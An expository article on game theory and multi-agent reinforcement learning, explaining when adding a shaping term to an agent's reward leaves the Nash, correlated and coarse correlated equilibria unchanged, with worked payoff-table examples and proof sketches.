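# When changing an agent's reward leaves the equilibria of a game unchanged

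## Games, equilibria and what it means to change a reward

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. Game theorists usually predict an equilibrium, which is a combination of behaviours where no party can gain by changing only its own. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. When several agents learn in a shared environment, their rewards define a game, so whoever sets the rewards determines which game the agents play.

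Designers often add a term to an agent's reward to make the agent learn faster or take account of other agents. Agent $i$'s reward then changes from $R_i$ to $R_i + F_i$, where $F_i$ is the shaping reward. The shaping reward can change which behaviour is best for a single agent. When there are several agents, each one's best behaviour depends on what the others do, so the designer needs to preserve the whole set of equilibria.

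### Stochastic games and best responses

The standard model is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has agents $1,\dots,n$, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent. In state $s$ all the agents act at once. Their joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ sets the odds $T(s' \mid s,a)$ of the next state $s'$ and gives each agent its own reward $R_i(s,a,s')$. The game is general-sum when the agents' rewards need be neither identical nor opposed. A one-shot game is the case with a single state and a single step, and there $u_i(a)$ is the usual symbol for agent $i$'s reward. (With a single state and many steps, the result is a repeated game, which differs a good deal once agents can remember.)

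A policy $\pi_i$ is an agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A Markov policy looks only at the current state; a history-dependent policy may also use everything that happened before. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps off counts for about a third of its face value. The expected return from state $s$, when the agents follow the joint policy $\pi$, is

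$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big].$$

A best response to $\pi_{-i}$, the policies of every agent except $i$, is a policy that maximizes agent $i$'s expected return while the others keep to $\pi_{-i}$. Finding one is a single-agent problem. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that averaging over the other agents' actions gives transition probabilities and rewards that depend only on the state and agent $i$'s action $a_i$. The result is a Markov decision process, the basic model of single-agent reinforcement learning, and its optimal policies are exactly agent $i$'s best responses. This reduction requires the other agents' policies to stay fixed, but they change while those agents are learning.

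### Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies $\pi^*$, one per agent, each a best response to the others. In symbols, for every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$,

$$V_i^{\pi^*}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i,\,\pi^*_{-i})}(s).$$

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) uses this definition. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) includes a looser one that averages over the starting state, so bad play in states nobody reaches doesn't stop a set of policies from being an equilibrium. Under either definition, every discounted stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has an equilibrium in Markov policies, though the agents may have to randomise.

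Nash equilibrium assumes that the agents randomise independently. Correlated equilibrium drops that assumption. A mediator draws a joint action from a distribution $\sigma$ and privately recommends to each agent its own part, much as a traffic light does at a crossing. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by departing after seeing the recommendation. For a one-shot game, this means that for every agent $i$ and every rule $\phi_i$ that maps recommended actions to substitutes,

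$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a \sigma(a)\,u_i(\phi_i(a_i),a_{-i}).$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agent must decide whether to depart before it sees its recommendation, so the only substitutes are fixed actions $a_i'$:

$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a \sigma(a)\,u_i(a_i',a_{-i}).$$

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference between correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose the mediator always recommends the same sign to both players, each sign a third of the time. Both earn 0, and a player who commits in advance to one sign also earns 0 on average, so the coarse condition holds. But a player told to play rock knows that the opponent will also play rock and can win by switching to paper, so the correlated condition fails. In stochastic games the two inequalities have the same form, with expected returns in place of payoffs, as in *Near-Optimal Policy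 Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024). Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one. Coarse correlated equilibrium matters in practice because many learning rules reach it. If no agent does worse over time than its best fixed action would have done, the frequencies of joint play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. No such general result exists for Nash equilibrium.

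### The prisoner's dilemma

One small game will serve as the test case throughout. Two agents each cooperate or defect, and the row agent's payoff comes first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while cooperating earns 3 and 0. Defecting is therefore each agent's only best response, whatever the other does, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. Correlated recommendations cannot sustain cooperation either, because an agent told to cooperate gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. Any $\sigma$ that ever recommends cooperation thus fails even the coarse condition, so all three equilibrium sets contain only the outcome (Defect, Defect).

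### Why designers add reward terms

The oldest reason for changing an agent's reward is to compensate for delay. Lu and colleagues use the example of soccer, where a learner rewarded only after a goal cannot tell which of the many preceding moves mattered. This is the credit assignment problem, and a shaping reward for intermediate progress eases it. The problem is worse with several agents, because they also cannot tell from a shared team reward whose moves mattered, and because each agent's surroundings change as the others learn.

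The benefit of shaping depends on how often the original reward arrives. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) trained agents to find paths through a crowded grid and gave them their accumulated reward every 10, 20 or 30 steps. With 16 agents, the dense reward their method learned gave a clear benefit when the original reward was delayed, but none when it arrived at every step.

The other common motive for changing rewards is to encourage cooperation. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), self-driving cars choose routes, and each car's reward combines its own travel time with a term for how its choice affects everyone's travel time. Terms like this may well change the equilibria, sometimes by design. In *The Game Changer Problem* (2026), a designer changes the reward matrix to make a chosen combination of actions the only equilibrium.

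In the dilemma, such a term can change the equilibrium. If each agent receives the sum of both rewards, the payoffs become 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when only one agent defects and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperation is then the best response to either action. Garrido-Merchán comments that this may be the right engineering decision, but that a designer should report it as a change to the problem, since it does more than speed up the solution. If the designer changes only the row agent's reward, that agent cooperates while the column agent still defects. The new equilibrium is (Cooperate, Defect), which is worse for the row agent because its original reward there is 0.

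### The best-response step

The one-sided change also shows the mechanism that the later proofs use. Adding a term to the row agent's reward did not change the column agent's incentives, so defection remained its best response. The equilibrium changed only because the row agent's best responses changed.

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy that satisfies one set of inequalities per agent, and the only reward in agent $j$'s set is $R_j$. If a designer changes only $R_i$, the other agents' inequalities stay the same.

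1. For every other agent $j$, the expected return $V_j$ depends on $R_j$, on the transition odds and on the policies. None of these has changed, so agent $j$'s inequalities are the same as before. (This assumes that no other agent's reward refers to agent $i$'s reward.)
2. Agent $i$'s inequalities together state that $\pi_i$ is a best response to $\pi_{-i}$. If agent $i$ has the same best responses as before to every $\pi_{-i}$, exactly the same joint policies satisfy them.
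3. The equilibria are the joint policies that satisfy all the families at once, so the set is the same.

If the designer changes several agents' rewards, the argument applies to each agent separately. In *Best response equivalence*, Morris and Ui call two games best-response equivalent when every agent has the same best responses in both. Abboud and Gal state as a corollary that such games have the same Nash equilibria. Agents' payoffs at an equilibrium may still differ between the two games.

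The hard part is always showing that best responses stay the same against *every* behaviour of the others, including random behaviour. Abboud and Gal replace the sparse reward with a learned one that ranks every pair of trajectories in the same order, and they prove that this preserves best responses when the environment is deterministic. But if the other agents randomise, agent $i$ is choosing among lotteries, and a ranking of trajectories is not enough to determine which lottery is best. Suppose three trajectories have returns 0, 1 and 3, and a new reward gives them 0, 2 and 3, which keeps their order. An even chance of the best and the worst has an average return of 1.5 under both rewards, so it beats the middle trajectory under the old reward and loses to it under the new one. Their guarantee therefore covers deterministic opponents but not randomising ones, and many games have equilibria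 only in mixed policies. In training, their method also only pushes the learned ranking towards the original one, so the two may still differ.

The step works almost unchanged for correlated equilibrium. Agent $i$ uses its recommendation to form a belief about what the others will do, and obeying the recommendation must be a best response to that belief. With three or more agents, the others' actions can be correlated under this belief, so "every behaviour of the others" has to include correlated behaviour.

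Preserving coarse correlated equilibria takes more than preserving best responses, because the equilibrium inequality averages over recommendations and so depends on how bad a bad action is, not only on which action is best. Suppose the row agent chooses Top, Middle or Bottom and the column agent chooses Left or Right. The row agent earns 1 at (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right), 0 at (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left), and −1 whenever it plays Middle; the column agent always earns 0. A mediator recommends (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) with probability 0.4 each, and (Middle, Left) and (Middle, Right) with probability 0.1 each. Obeying earns the row agent $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ on average and the best fixed action earns 0.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Lowering the payoff of Middle to −2 changes no best responses, since Middle was never one, but obeying now earns only 0.4, less than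 the 0.5 from the best fixed action, so the recommendations no longer form a coarse correlated equilibrium. A stronger premise that covers all three equilibrium notions in one-shot games is that, for each combination of the others' actions, the payoff *difference* between any two of agent $i$'s actions stays the same.

### Three claims that sound alike

"This term does not change the equilibria" can mean that the set of equilibria stays the same in one particular game. It can also mean that the set would stay the same whatever the original rewards were, and from here on a *neutral change* is a change with this second property. People sometimes also take the statement to mean that the agents will learn the same behaviour.

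A change in reward can preserve the equilibria of one game but not those of another. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding 3 to the row agent's payoff for mutual cooperation raises it to 6, which makes cooperation the row agent's best response to cooperation. But the column agent still always defects, and the row agent's best response to defection is still to defect, so (Defect, Defect) remains the only equilibrium. The bonus changes only the row agent's response to cooperation, which the column agent never chooses in equilibrium. In a game where the column agent has reason to cooperate, the same bonus moves the equilibrium from (Defect, Cooperate) to (Cooperate, Cooperate), so the bonus is not neutral.

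Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, makes the same distinction, and says that a transformation "universally preserves" Nash equilibria if the set stays the same for every input game. Tewolde also proves a converse to the best-response step. If a transformation that changes each payoff separately preserves the Nash set in every game, it must also preserve the best responses in every game. This converse fails for a single game, as the bonus shows.

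Lu and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping, in which $F$ is built from a number attached to each state, leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. They also prove that for any other shaping reward of the kind they consider, there *may exist* transition probabilities and rewards for which the set changes. A shaping reward that is not potential-based therefore lacks a guarantee that covers every game, but it may still leave the equilibria of a particular game unchanged.

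The guarantee about learning does not follow from either claim. When a game has several equilibria, a reward change that leaves them all unchanged can still affect which one the agents reach.

### Which policies count

The set of equilibria depends on which policies the agents may use. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* notes that if the other agents play Markov policies, some Markov policy is a best response for agent $i$, even among all history-dependent policies. An equilibrium in Markov policies therefore remains an equilibrium when agents may also use history-dependent ones. But allowing history-dependent policies can add new equilibria, and a change of reward may affect only those.

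If the agents play the dilemma forever with $\gamma = 0.6$, constant defection is the only equilibrium in Markov policies. With memory, it is also an equilibrium for both agents to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect for good, because cooperating forever is worth $3/(1-0.6) = 7.5$, while defecting brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 6.5. Raising the row agent's payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 9 leaves the Markov equilibrium set unchanged, because defection was already its best reply in any single round. But defecting against a cooperator is now worth 10.5 to the row agent, so the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

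## One-shot games: terms that do not depend on the agent's own action

In a one-shot game, the agents have no past to react to and no later states to influence. An added reward term can therefore affect an agent's choice only by rewarding some of its actions more than others in that single step. So the neutral terms are exactly those that do not depend on the agent's own action.

### The theorem and its proof

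Suppose a designer replaces each agent's payoff $u_i$ by

$$u_i'(a) = \alpha_i\,u_i(a) + c_i(a_{-i}), \qquad \alpha_i > 0.$$

Here $c_i$ is an *others-only term*, which can depend on the other agents' actions but not on agent $i$'s own. The factor $\alpha_i$ only changes the unit of agent $i$'s payoffs. Tewolde calls the whole change a positive affine transformation. The new game has the same Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria as the old one.

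One calculation proves all three claims. Take any distribution $\sigma$ over joint actions and any substitution rule $\phi_i$. In the new game, agent $i$'s gain from using the substitutes is

$$\sum_a \sigma(a)\big[u_i'(\phi_i(a_i),a_{-i}) - u_i'(a)\big] = \alpha_i \sum_a \sigma(a)\big[u_i(\phi_i(a_i),a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\big].$$

The substitution changes only agent $i$'s action, so the term $c_i(a_{-i})$ is the same for both actions and cancels in the subtraction. The new gain is $\alpha_i$ times the old gain and has the same sign.

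Whether a strategy profile is a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium depends only on whether any such gains are positive, so neither set of equilibria changes. The Nash equilibria are the correlated equilibria in which the agents randomise independently, so they do not change either.

Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, give a small example. In the battle of the sexes, two agents want to attend the same event, but the row agent prefers the opera and the column agent prefers the football:

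| | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

The row agent then receives 1 extra whenever the column agent chooses the opera. Its payoffs in that column rise from 3 to 4 for the opera and from 0 to 1 for the football, so the opera is still better by 3. Both agents choosing the opera and both choosing the football remain equilibria. The mixed equilibrium is also unchanged, with the row agent choosing the opera with probability 3/5 and the column agent with probability 2/5.

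The factor $\alpha_i$ has to be the same for every combination of the other agents' actions. If the designer doubles the row agent's payoffs only in the opera column, the two pure equilibria remain, but the mixed one changes. The row agent is now indifferent when the column agent chooses the opera with probability 1/4, since $6 \times 1/4 = 2 \times 3/4$.

### Payoffs and welfare can change

An others-only term changes an agent's expected payoff at an equilibrium by the term's average value there. In the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes, the extra payment raises the row agent's expected payoff from 1.2 to 1.6. An others-only term can also change which equilibrium an agent prefers. If the row agent receives 2 extra whenever the column agent chooses the football, it earns 4 when both are at the football and 3 when both are at the opera, so both agents now prefer to meet at the football.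 The equilibrium set is the same, but these two equilibria used to have equal total rewards, and now the total is higher at the football. Someone choosing among the equilibria by total reward would therefore have a reason to pick the football.

The effect on efficiency can be drastic. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes some agent better off without making another worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the one outcome that is *not* Pareto optimal, which is why the game is a dilemma. Now take 1 away from each agent when the other defects and 6 when the other cooperates:

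| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −3, −3 | −1, −1 |
| **Defect** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defection still gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so the equilibria are the same. But mutual defection is now the best outcome for both agents and the only Pareto-optimal one. The numbers follow a general construction by Candogan and colleagues, who prove that others-only terms can make the pure Nash equilibria of a game coincide with its Pareto-optimal outcomes. (The game has to have a pure equilibrium, a condition that their theorem omits, because every finite game has at least one Pareto-optimal outcome.)

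A designer who adds an others-only term should therefore judge the resulting behaviour by the original rewards, because the added term can make the same equilibrium look efficient or wasteful without affecting anyone's choice.

### How much of a payoff table is free

Candogan and colleagues use this theorem to split any finite game into three parts. Their *nonstrategic* component collects everything that an others-only term could add or remove. The remainder splits into a potential component, in which one function of the joint action accounts for every agent's gains from switching, and a harmonic component, which contains cycles of conflict like those in rock-paper-scissors. (This potential is a function of joint actions. It is a different object from the potential $\Phi(s)$ that potential-based shaping attaches to states.)

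To find the nonstrategic component, take each combination of the others' actions and average agent $i$'s payoff over its own actions. If agent $i$ has $h_i$ actions, this gives

$$u_i^{N}(a_{-i}) = \frac{1}{h_i}\sum_{b_i} u_i(b_i,a_{-i}).$$

Subtracting agent $i$'s average payoff against each combination of the others' actions leaves a normalised table in which its payoffs against each combination average to zero. In the dilemma, the averages are 4 against a cooperator and 0.5 against a defector. The normalised payoffs are therefore −1 for cooperating and +1 for defecting against a cooperator, and −0.5 and +0.5 against a defector. Two payoff tables differ by an others-only term exactly when their normalised tables are the same.

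The normalisation also shows how much freedom a designer has to change payoffs without changing the equilibria. The dilemma has eight payoffs, and the designer can freely choose four numbers, one for each agent and each action of the other agent. If every agent has $h$ actions, the number of free choices is $1/h$ of the number of payoffs.

### No other added term is neutral

The converse has a short proof if the designer only adds a term. Suppose $F_i$ depends on agent $i$'s own action, so that for some $a_{-i}$ it is larger when the agent plays $a_i$ than when it plays $b_i$. Let all agents' original payoffs be zero. Every joint action is then a Nash equilibrium, including $(b_i, a_{-i})$. Once the designer adds $F_i$, agent $i$ gains by switching from $b_i$ to $a_i$, so $(b_i, a_{-i})$ is no longer an equilibrium. It also fails the correlated and coarse conditions, because if a mediator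 always recommends $(b_i, a_{-i})$, agent $i$ does better by always playing $a_i$ than by following the recommendation. So for each of the three equilibrium notions, the neutral added terms in one-shot games are exactly the others-only terms.

Designers also change rewards in ways other than addition, for example by clipping them or taking their logarithm. Tewolde covers these with a more general theorem. It concerns transformations that compute each new payoff from the same agent's old payoff at the same joint action, using a function that may differ from one agent and one joint action to the next. If such a transformation preserves the Nash set of every game, it must be positive affine, and the same is true if it preserves the best responses in every game. The proof goes roughly as follows:

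1. If all the other agents have constant payoffs, agent $i$'s best responses alone determine the Nash equilibria, so the transformation must preserve them.
2. The function applied to agent $i$'s payoff cannot depend on agent $i$'s own action. If it did, it would favour some actions over others for reasons unconnected with the original payoffs.
3. Against opponents who randomise, agent $i$ compares averages. For those comparisons to survive in every game, raising an old payoff by a given amount must raise the new payoff by an amount that depends neither on the starting point nor on the others' actions.
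4. An increasing function with this property is a straight line. Its slope is $\alpha_i$, and its intercept can vary only with the others' actions, which makes it $c_i(a_{-i})$.

Taking the square root of each reward fails at step 3. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 4, and a risky one gives 9 or 0, depending on which of two equally likely actions the opponent takes. The risky action has the higher average reward, 4.5 compared with 4, but after taking square roots its average is 1.5 and the safe action's is 2.

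The theorem covers only transformations that compute each new payoff from payoffs at the same joint action. It therefore doesn't cover Candogan and colleagues' normalisation, which subtracts an average over agent $i$'s actions and so uses payoffs from several joint actions. That normalisation preserves all three equilibrium sets in every game, because the average it subtracts depends only on the other agents' actions. The theorem also doesn't rule out transformations that work only on a narrower class of games. Tewolde mentions both possibilities in a later version written with Vincent Conitzer.

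### Comparing two particular games

A designer usually cares about one particular game, where a term that depends on the agent's own action may leave the equilibria unchanged. Morris and Ui work out when two games have the same best responses. Outside a set of exceptional payoffs, the two games must have the same pairs of actions that can tie as best responses to some belief about what the others will do. For each such pair, the payoff differences in one game must also be a positive multiple of the differences in the other. The multiple can vary from pair to pair, whereas a positive affine transformation uses a single multiple for all of an agent's actions.

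Their example is a symmetric game with three actions. An agent's own action determines the row:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Doubling the payoffs of action 1 alone, to 2, −2 and −4, leaves every best response unchanged. Action 1 still beats action 2 under the same beliefs, because action 2 always pays 0. The comparison between actions 1 and 3 changes, but this doesn't affect the best response, because action 2 is better than both whenever they are equally good. The doubling adds a term that depends on the agent's own action, and it preserves the Nash and correlated equilibria of this game even though it is not neutral.

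Tewolde and Conitzer prove that deciding whether two three-player games have the same best responses is co-NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably does not exist. Even deciding whether a given action is ever a best response to independently randomising opponents is NP-hard with three players. By contrast, checking that an added term is others-only takes a single pass through the payoff table.

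### Adding another agent's reward

The simplest way to make agent 1 take account of agent 2 is to replace $u_1$ by $u_1 + w\,u_2$, where the weight $w$ sets how much agent 2's reward counts. If agent 1's action has no effect on $u_2$, then $w\,u_2$ is an others-only term and the change is neutral for every $w$, including negative ones. Suppose agent 2 decides when a ferry leaves and earns a reward that depends only on the hour, while agent 1 decides when to arrive at the pier. Paying agent 1 a share of the ferry's reward gives it no reason to arrive at a different time. (This relies on the game ending there; an action can also affect another agent's reward through later states or in later rounds.)

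In the prisoner's dilemma each agent's action does affect the other's reward. If the designer changes only the row agent's payoff, the game becomes:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $3+3w$, 3 | $5w$, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | $1+w$, 1 |

The column agent still defects whatever the row agent does, so only the row agent's reply to defection matters. Defecting gives it a reward of $1+w$ and cooperating gives it $5w$, and the two are equal at $w = 1/4$.

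- Below 1/4, defection is still the row agent's best response to either action, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium.
- At exactly 1/4, the row agent is indifferent, and every mixture of its two actions forms an equilibrium with a defecting column agent.
- Above 1/4, the only equilibrium is (Cooperate, Defect). In original rewards the row agent falls from 1 to 0 and the column agent rises from 1 to 5.

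At $w = 1/2$, the row agent's new reward is 2.5 at the new equilibrium, where it is exploited, and would be 1.5 under mutual defection. Exploitation therefore raises its new reward even though it lowers its original reward.

The threshold is the row agent's loss from cooperating divided by the column agent's gain. Against a defector, the row agent loses 1 by cooperating and the column agent gains 4, so the row agent prefers to cooperate once $w$ exceeds 1/4. Against a cooperator, the row agent loses 2 and the column agent gains 3, so the threshold is 2/3. In the one-sided case, this second threshold doesn't affect the equilibrium, because the column agent never cooperates. If the designer instead uses a weighted average $(1-\lambda)u_1 + \lambda u_2$, dividing by $1-\lambda$ gives the same problem with $w = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$, and the first threshold becomes $\lambda = 1/5$.

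When $w$ is below 1/4, the added term changes the agent's incentives, but not by enough to change the equilibrium. At $w = 0.1$, it makes cooperating against a defector more attractive by 0.4, but defecting against a defector gains 1 in the original game. The same term would change the equilibrium of a dilemma in which that gain was only 0.3. Morris and Ui's proportionality condition places no restriction here, because defection is the only action that is ever a best response and so no two actions can tie as best responses. The equilibrium survives as long as defection stays dominant.

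A bound from Candogan and colleagues can be used to estimate such margins without solving the new game. If the payoffs of two games differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then at any equilibrium of one, no agent could gain more than $2\varepsilon$ in the other by changing its action. Together with the theorem, this means a designer needs to measure only how far the added term is from the nearest others-only term. In the dilemma, $u_2$ is 3 or 0 when the column agent cooperates, and 5 or 1 when it defects, depending on the row agent's action. The midpoints are 1.5 and 3, so $w\,u_2$ is always within $2w$ of an others-only term. At any equilibrium of the changed game, the row agent could therefore gain at most $4w$ in original payoffs by switching. At (Cooperate, Defect) it could gain 1, so that outcome cannot be an equilibrium of the changed game while $w$ is below 1/4. The bound is exact in this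 game, but it can be loose in others.

The result is different if the designer changes both agents' rewards. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium up to $w = 1/4$. Between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent's best response is the opposite of the other's action, so (Cooperate, Defect) and (Defect, Cooperate) are both equilibria, along with a mixed one. At $w = 1/2$, each agent cooperates with probability 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium and earns about 2.56 in original rewards, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Above 2/3, cooperation is the best response to either action, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. This range includes the familiar case $w = 1$, in which both agents receive the sum of rewards. Making cooperation the only equilibrium of this game therefore requires both agents to give enough weight to the other's reward.

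### Nash equilibria can survive while correlated ones do not

A change that is not neutral may also preserve one kind of equilibrium and destroy another. Lloyd Shapley's 3×3 game is a convenient example:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random, which earns each of them 1/3. A mediator can raise this to 1/2 each by drawing one of the six off-diagonal cells, each with probability 1/6. If the mediator tells player 1 to play row 1, player 1 knows that player 2 is equally likely to play column 2 or column 3. Against that mixture, rows 1 and 3 both earn 1/2 and row 2 earns nothing, so player 1 gains nothing by deviating. The same is true of the other recommendations, so the distribution is a correlated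 equilibrium.

Adding −0.1, +0.1 and 0 to player 1's payoffs in row 3 changes them to −0.1, 1.1 and 0. The added term depends on player 1's own action, since it applies only to row 3, but it averages to zero against an opponent who mixes uniformly. Uniform mixing therefore remains a Nash equilibrium.

It also remains the only one. Suppose player 1 never used row 1. Column 2 pays player 2 only against row 1, so player 2 would drop it. Row 3 needs column 2 for its positive payoff, so player 1 would drop row 3 as well and always play row 2. Player 2 would answer with column 3, and the best reply to column 3 is row 1, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out leaving either of the other rows unused. Player 1 must therefore be indifferent among all three rows, and if $y_k$ is the probability of column $k$, this means

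$$y_3 = y_1 = 1.1\,y_2 - 0.1\,y_1.$$

These equations make the three columns equally likely. Player 2 then has to be indifferent too, which makes the three rows equally likely.

The mediator's scheme does not survive. Told to play row 1, player 1 still expects 0.5 from obeying, but row 3 now earns $1.1/2 = 0.55$. Adjusting the six probabilities cannot repair it. Write $p_{jk}$ for the probability of recommending row $j$ and column $k$. If the mediator avoids the diagonal, the conditions for obeying include

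$$p_{13} \ge 1.1\,p_{12} \ge 1.1\,p_{32} \ge 1.1\,p_{31} \ge 1.1\,p_{21} \ge 1.1\,p_{23} \ge 1.1\,p_{13}.$$

The first and last terms give $p_{13} \ge 1.1\,p_{13}$, so $p_{13}$ must be zero, and then all the other probabilities must be zero too. This is impossible because they sum to 1, so every correlated equilibrium of the changed game puts positive probability on the diagonal.

The Nash condition requires player 1's choice to be optimal only against the uniform mixture, where the added term averages out. The correlated condition also requires it to be optimal under the beliefs that a recommendation produces, and actions that earn the same against the uniform mixture can earn different amounts under those beliefs. The coarse condition does not involve those beliefs, and the original six-cell distribution still satisfies it because obeying earns player 1 an average of 0.5, while any fixed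 row earns 1/3.

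## When actions affect others only through later states

The ferry passenger could receive a share of the ferry's reward without changing its behaviour because the game ended after one step. In a stochastic game, an action also helps determine the next state, which affects what everyone can earn from then on. Giving agent 1 a share of agent 2's reward may therefore change agent 1's behaviour even when agent 1's actions have no *immediate* effect on that reward, because they may still influence which states agent 2 faces later. Having no immediate effect means that $r_2(s,a)$, agent 2's expected reward for the current step, does not depend on $a_1$.

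### Immediate and later influence

Work on reciprocity already separates the two kinds of effect. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, measure how much agent $i$'s action changes agent $j$'s expected return, compared with the average over the actions that agent $i$'s policy might have chosen. The measure splits into two parts:

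$$\big[r_j(s,a)-\bar r_j(s,a_{-i})\big] \;+\; \gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'\mid s,a)-\bar T(s'\mid s,a_{-i})\big]V_j(s').$$

A bar marks an average over agent $i$'s policy. The first bracket is the immediate effect, and the sum is the effect through the next state. If agent $i$ has no immediate effect on agent $j$, the first bracket is zero, but the sum can still be large. (The equation printed in the paper omits a factor of $T(s'\mid s,a)$ inside the sum; the form above follows from the definition.)

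Zhou and colleagues use both parts. Their agents, called Reciprocators, keep a running balance of how much another agent has helped or harmed them, net of what they have done in return. At each step, a Reciprocator receives an extra reward equal to this balance multiplied by its own influence on the other agent's return. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that giving both agents this reward arguably turns a social dilemma into a cooperative game. They respond that the reward encourages agents to shape each other's behaviour and does not reward cooperation itself. This explains the reward's purpose but leaves open whether it changes the equilibria. They do not claim that the absence of immediate effects guarantees unchanged equilibria. No published theorem appears to make that claim either, and a small example is enough to refute it.

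### The cleaning example

Agent 1 decides once whether to clean a shared workspace, and cleaning reduces its reward by 1. In the next state, agent 2 earns 3 if the workspace is clean and nothing if it is dirty, and then the game ends. The discount factor is 0.9. Agent 1's choice does not affect what agent 2 earns in the same step. Under the original rewards, agent 1 does not clean.

Now add $w\,r_2$ to agent 1's reward. Cleaning has a return of

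$$-1 + 0.9\times 3w = 2.7w - 1,$$

and not cleaning has a return of 0. Agent 1 therefore cleans once $w$ exceeds $1/2.7$, or about 0.37, and the equilibrium changes even though the no-immediate-effect condition holds throughout.

The threshold depends on how long the effect takes to arrive and how long it lasts. If agent 2 received its reward of 3 ten steps after the cleaning, the discounted benefit would be about 1.05 and the threshold about 0.96. If one cleaning kept the workspace clean for good and agent 2 earned 3 in every later step, the discounted benefit would be 27, many times the reward lost by cleaning, and a weight of 0.04 would be enough even though none of the benefit arrives in the current step.

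A reciprocity reward has a similar effect. If earlier play left agent 1 with a balance of $B$ in agent 2's favour, the extra reward would make cleaning more attractive by $2.7B$. Agent 1 would clean once $B$ exceeded the same 0.37.

Whether an effect counts as immediate also depends on when the designer records the reward. Suppose agent 2 receives 2.7 when agent 1 cleans, instead of 3 one step later. Every policy has the same return from the start of the game as before, but agent 1 now has an immediate effect on agent 2's reward. A condition for equilibria to stay the same should not depend on when a reward is given if the discounted total is the same.

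The absence of immediate effects is enough to leave the equilibria unchanged when $\gamma = 0$, because later states then carry no weight. It is also enough for a counterfactual term that compares only the others' same-step rewards with those under the agent's default action, because that term is then always zero. If the added term is a plain share of another agent's reward and $\gamma > 0$, the designer has to consider how the agent's actions affect that reward at all later steps.

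### The general condition

Keep the transition odds and the discount factor fixed, and let a designer add $F_i(s,a,s')$ to agent $i$'s reward. The expected discounted total of the added term is

$$D_i^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t F_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big],$$

and agent $i$'s new return is $V_i^{\pi}(s) + D_i^{\pi}(s)$. The change is neutral exactly when, for every combination of the others' policies $\pi_{-i}$ and every starting state $s$, $D_i^{\pi}(s)$ is the same for all of agent $i$'s own policies. The total may be large, and it may vary with what the others do, but agent $i$ must have no way to raise or lower it.

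One direction works as it does in one-shot games. A total that does not depend on $\pi_i$ adds the same amount to both sides of each best-response inequality, so it cancels.

The other direction needs a game in which the added term does damage:

1. Suppose that against some $\pi_{-i}$, and from some state $s$, two of agent $i$'s policies lead to different expected totals of $F_i$.
2. Let agent $i$'s original reward be $-F_i/2$ and every other agent's reward be zero. Agent $i$'s return is then $-D_i/2$, so its best responses to $\pi_{-i}$ are the policies with the lowest total of $F_i$. The other agents are indifferent, so any such policy forms a Nash equilibrium with $\pi_{-i}$.
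3. Now add $F_i$. Agent $i$'s reward becomes $+F_i/2$ and its return becomes $+D_i/2$. The policy that was best against $\pi_{-i}$ is now the worst, and from state $s$ some other policy is strictly better. The old equilibrium has disappeared.

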